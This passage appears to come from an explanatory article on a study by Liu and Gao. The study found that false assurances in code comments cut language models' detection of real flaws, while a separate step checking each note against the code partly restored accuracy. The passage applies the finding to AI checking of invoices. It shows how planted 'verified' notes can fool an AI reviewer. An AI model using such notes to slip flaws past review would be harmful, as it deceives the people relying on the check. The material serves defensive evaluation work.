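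False assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. When a note claimed that a check was missing, the models tended to look for it and find it, but when a note claimed that a check was present, they often accepted the claim without looking. A repeat with seven new models showed the same difference. True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance.

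Telling the models to be sceptical did not work reliably, and the best such instruction failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new cases. It worked better to have a model compare each note with the code in a separate step, then give the main model the results showing which notes were false. For one model, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not reduce it when the notes were true. For another, the gain was about half as large and may have been due to chance.

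A checklist may even make review less accurate. In a small preliminary test, one model judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly when it simply examined the code step by step. When it worked through a list of points to settle, drawn from the program's notes, it judged only five or six correctly because it called more code safe.

Code differs from invoices, but accounting software also produces many assurances, such as "vendor verified", "matches purchase order" and "no duplicate found". A company that uses a second model should have it compare each assurance with the documents in a separate step. A person needs to check those that the documents can't confirm, such as a note that somebody confirmed the bank details by phone. The company should also plant false assurances among its known-answer cases, because testing the checker only on false alarms would make it look better than it is.
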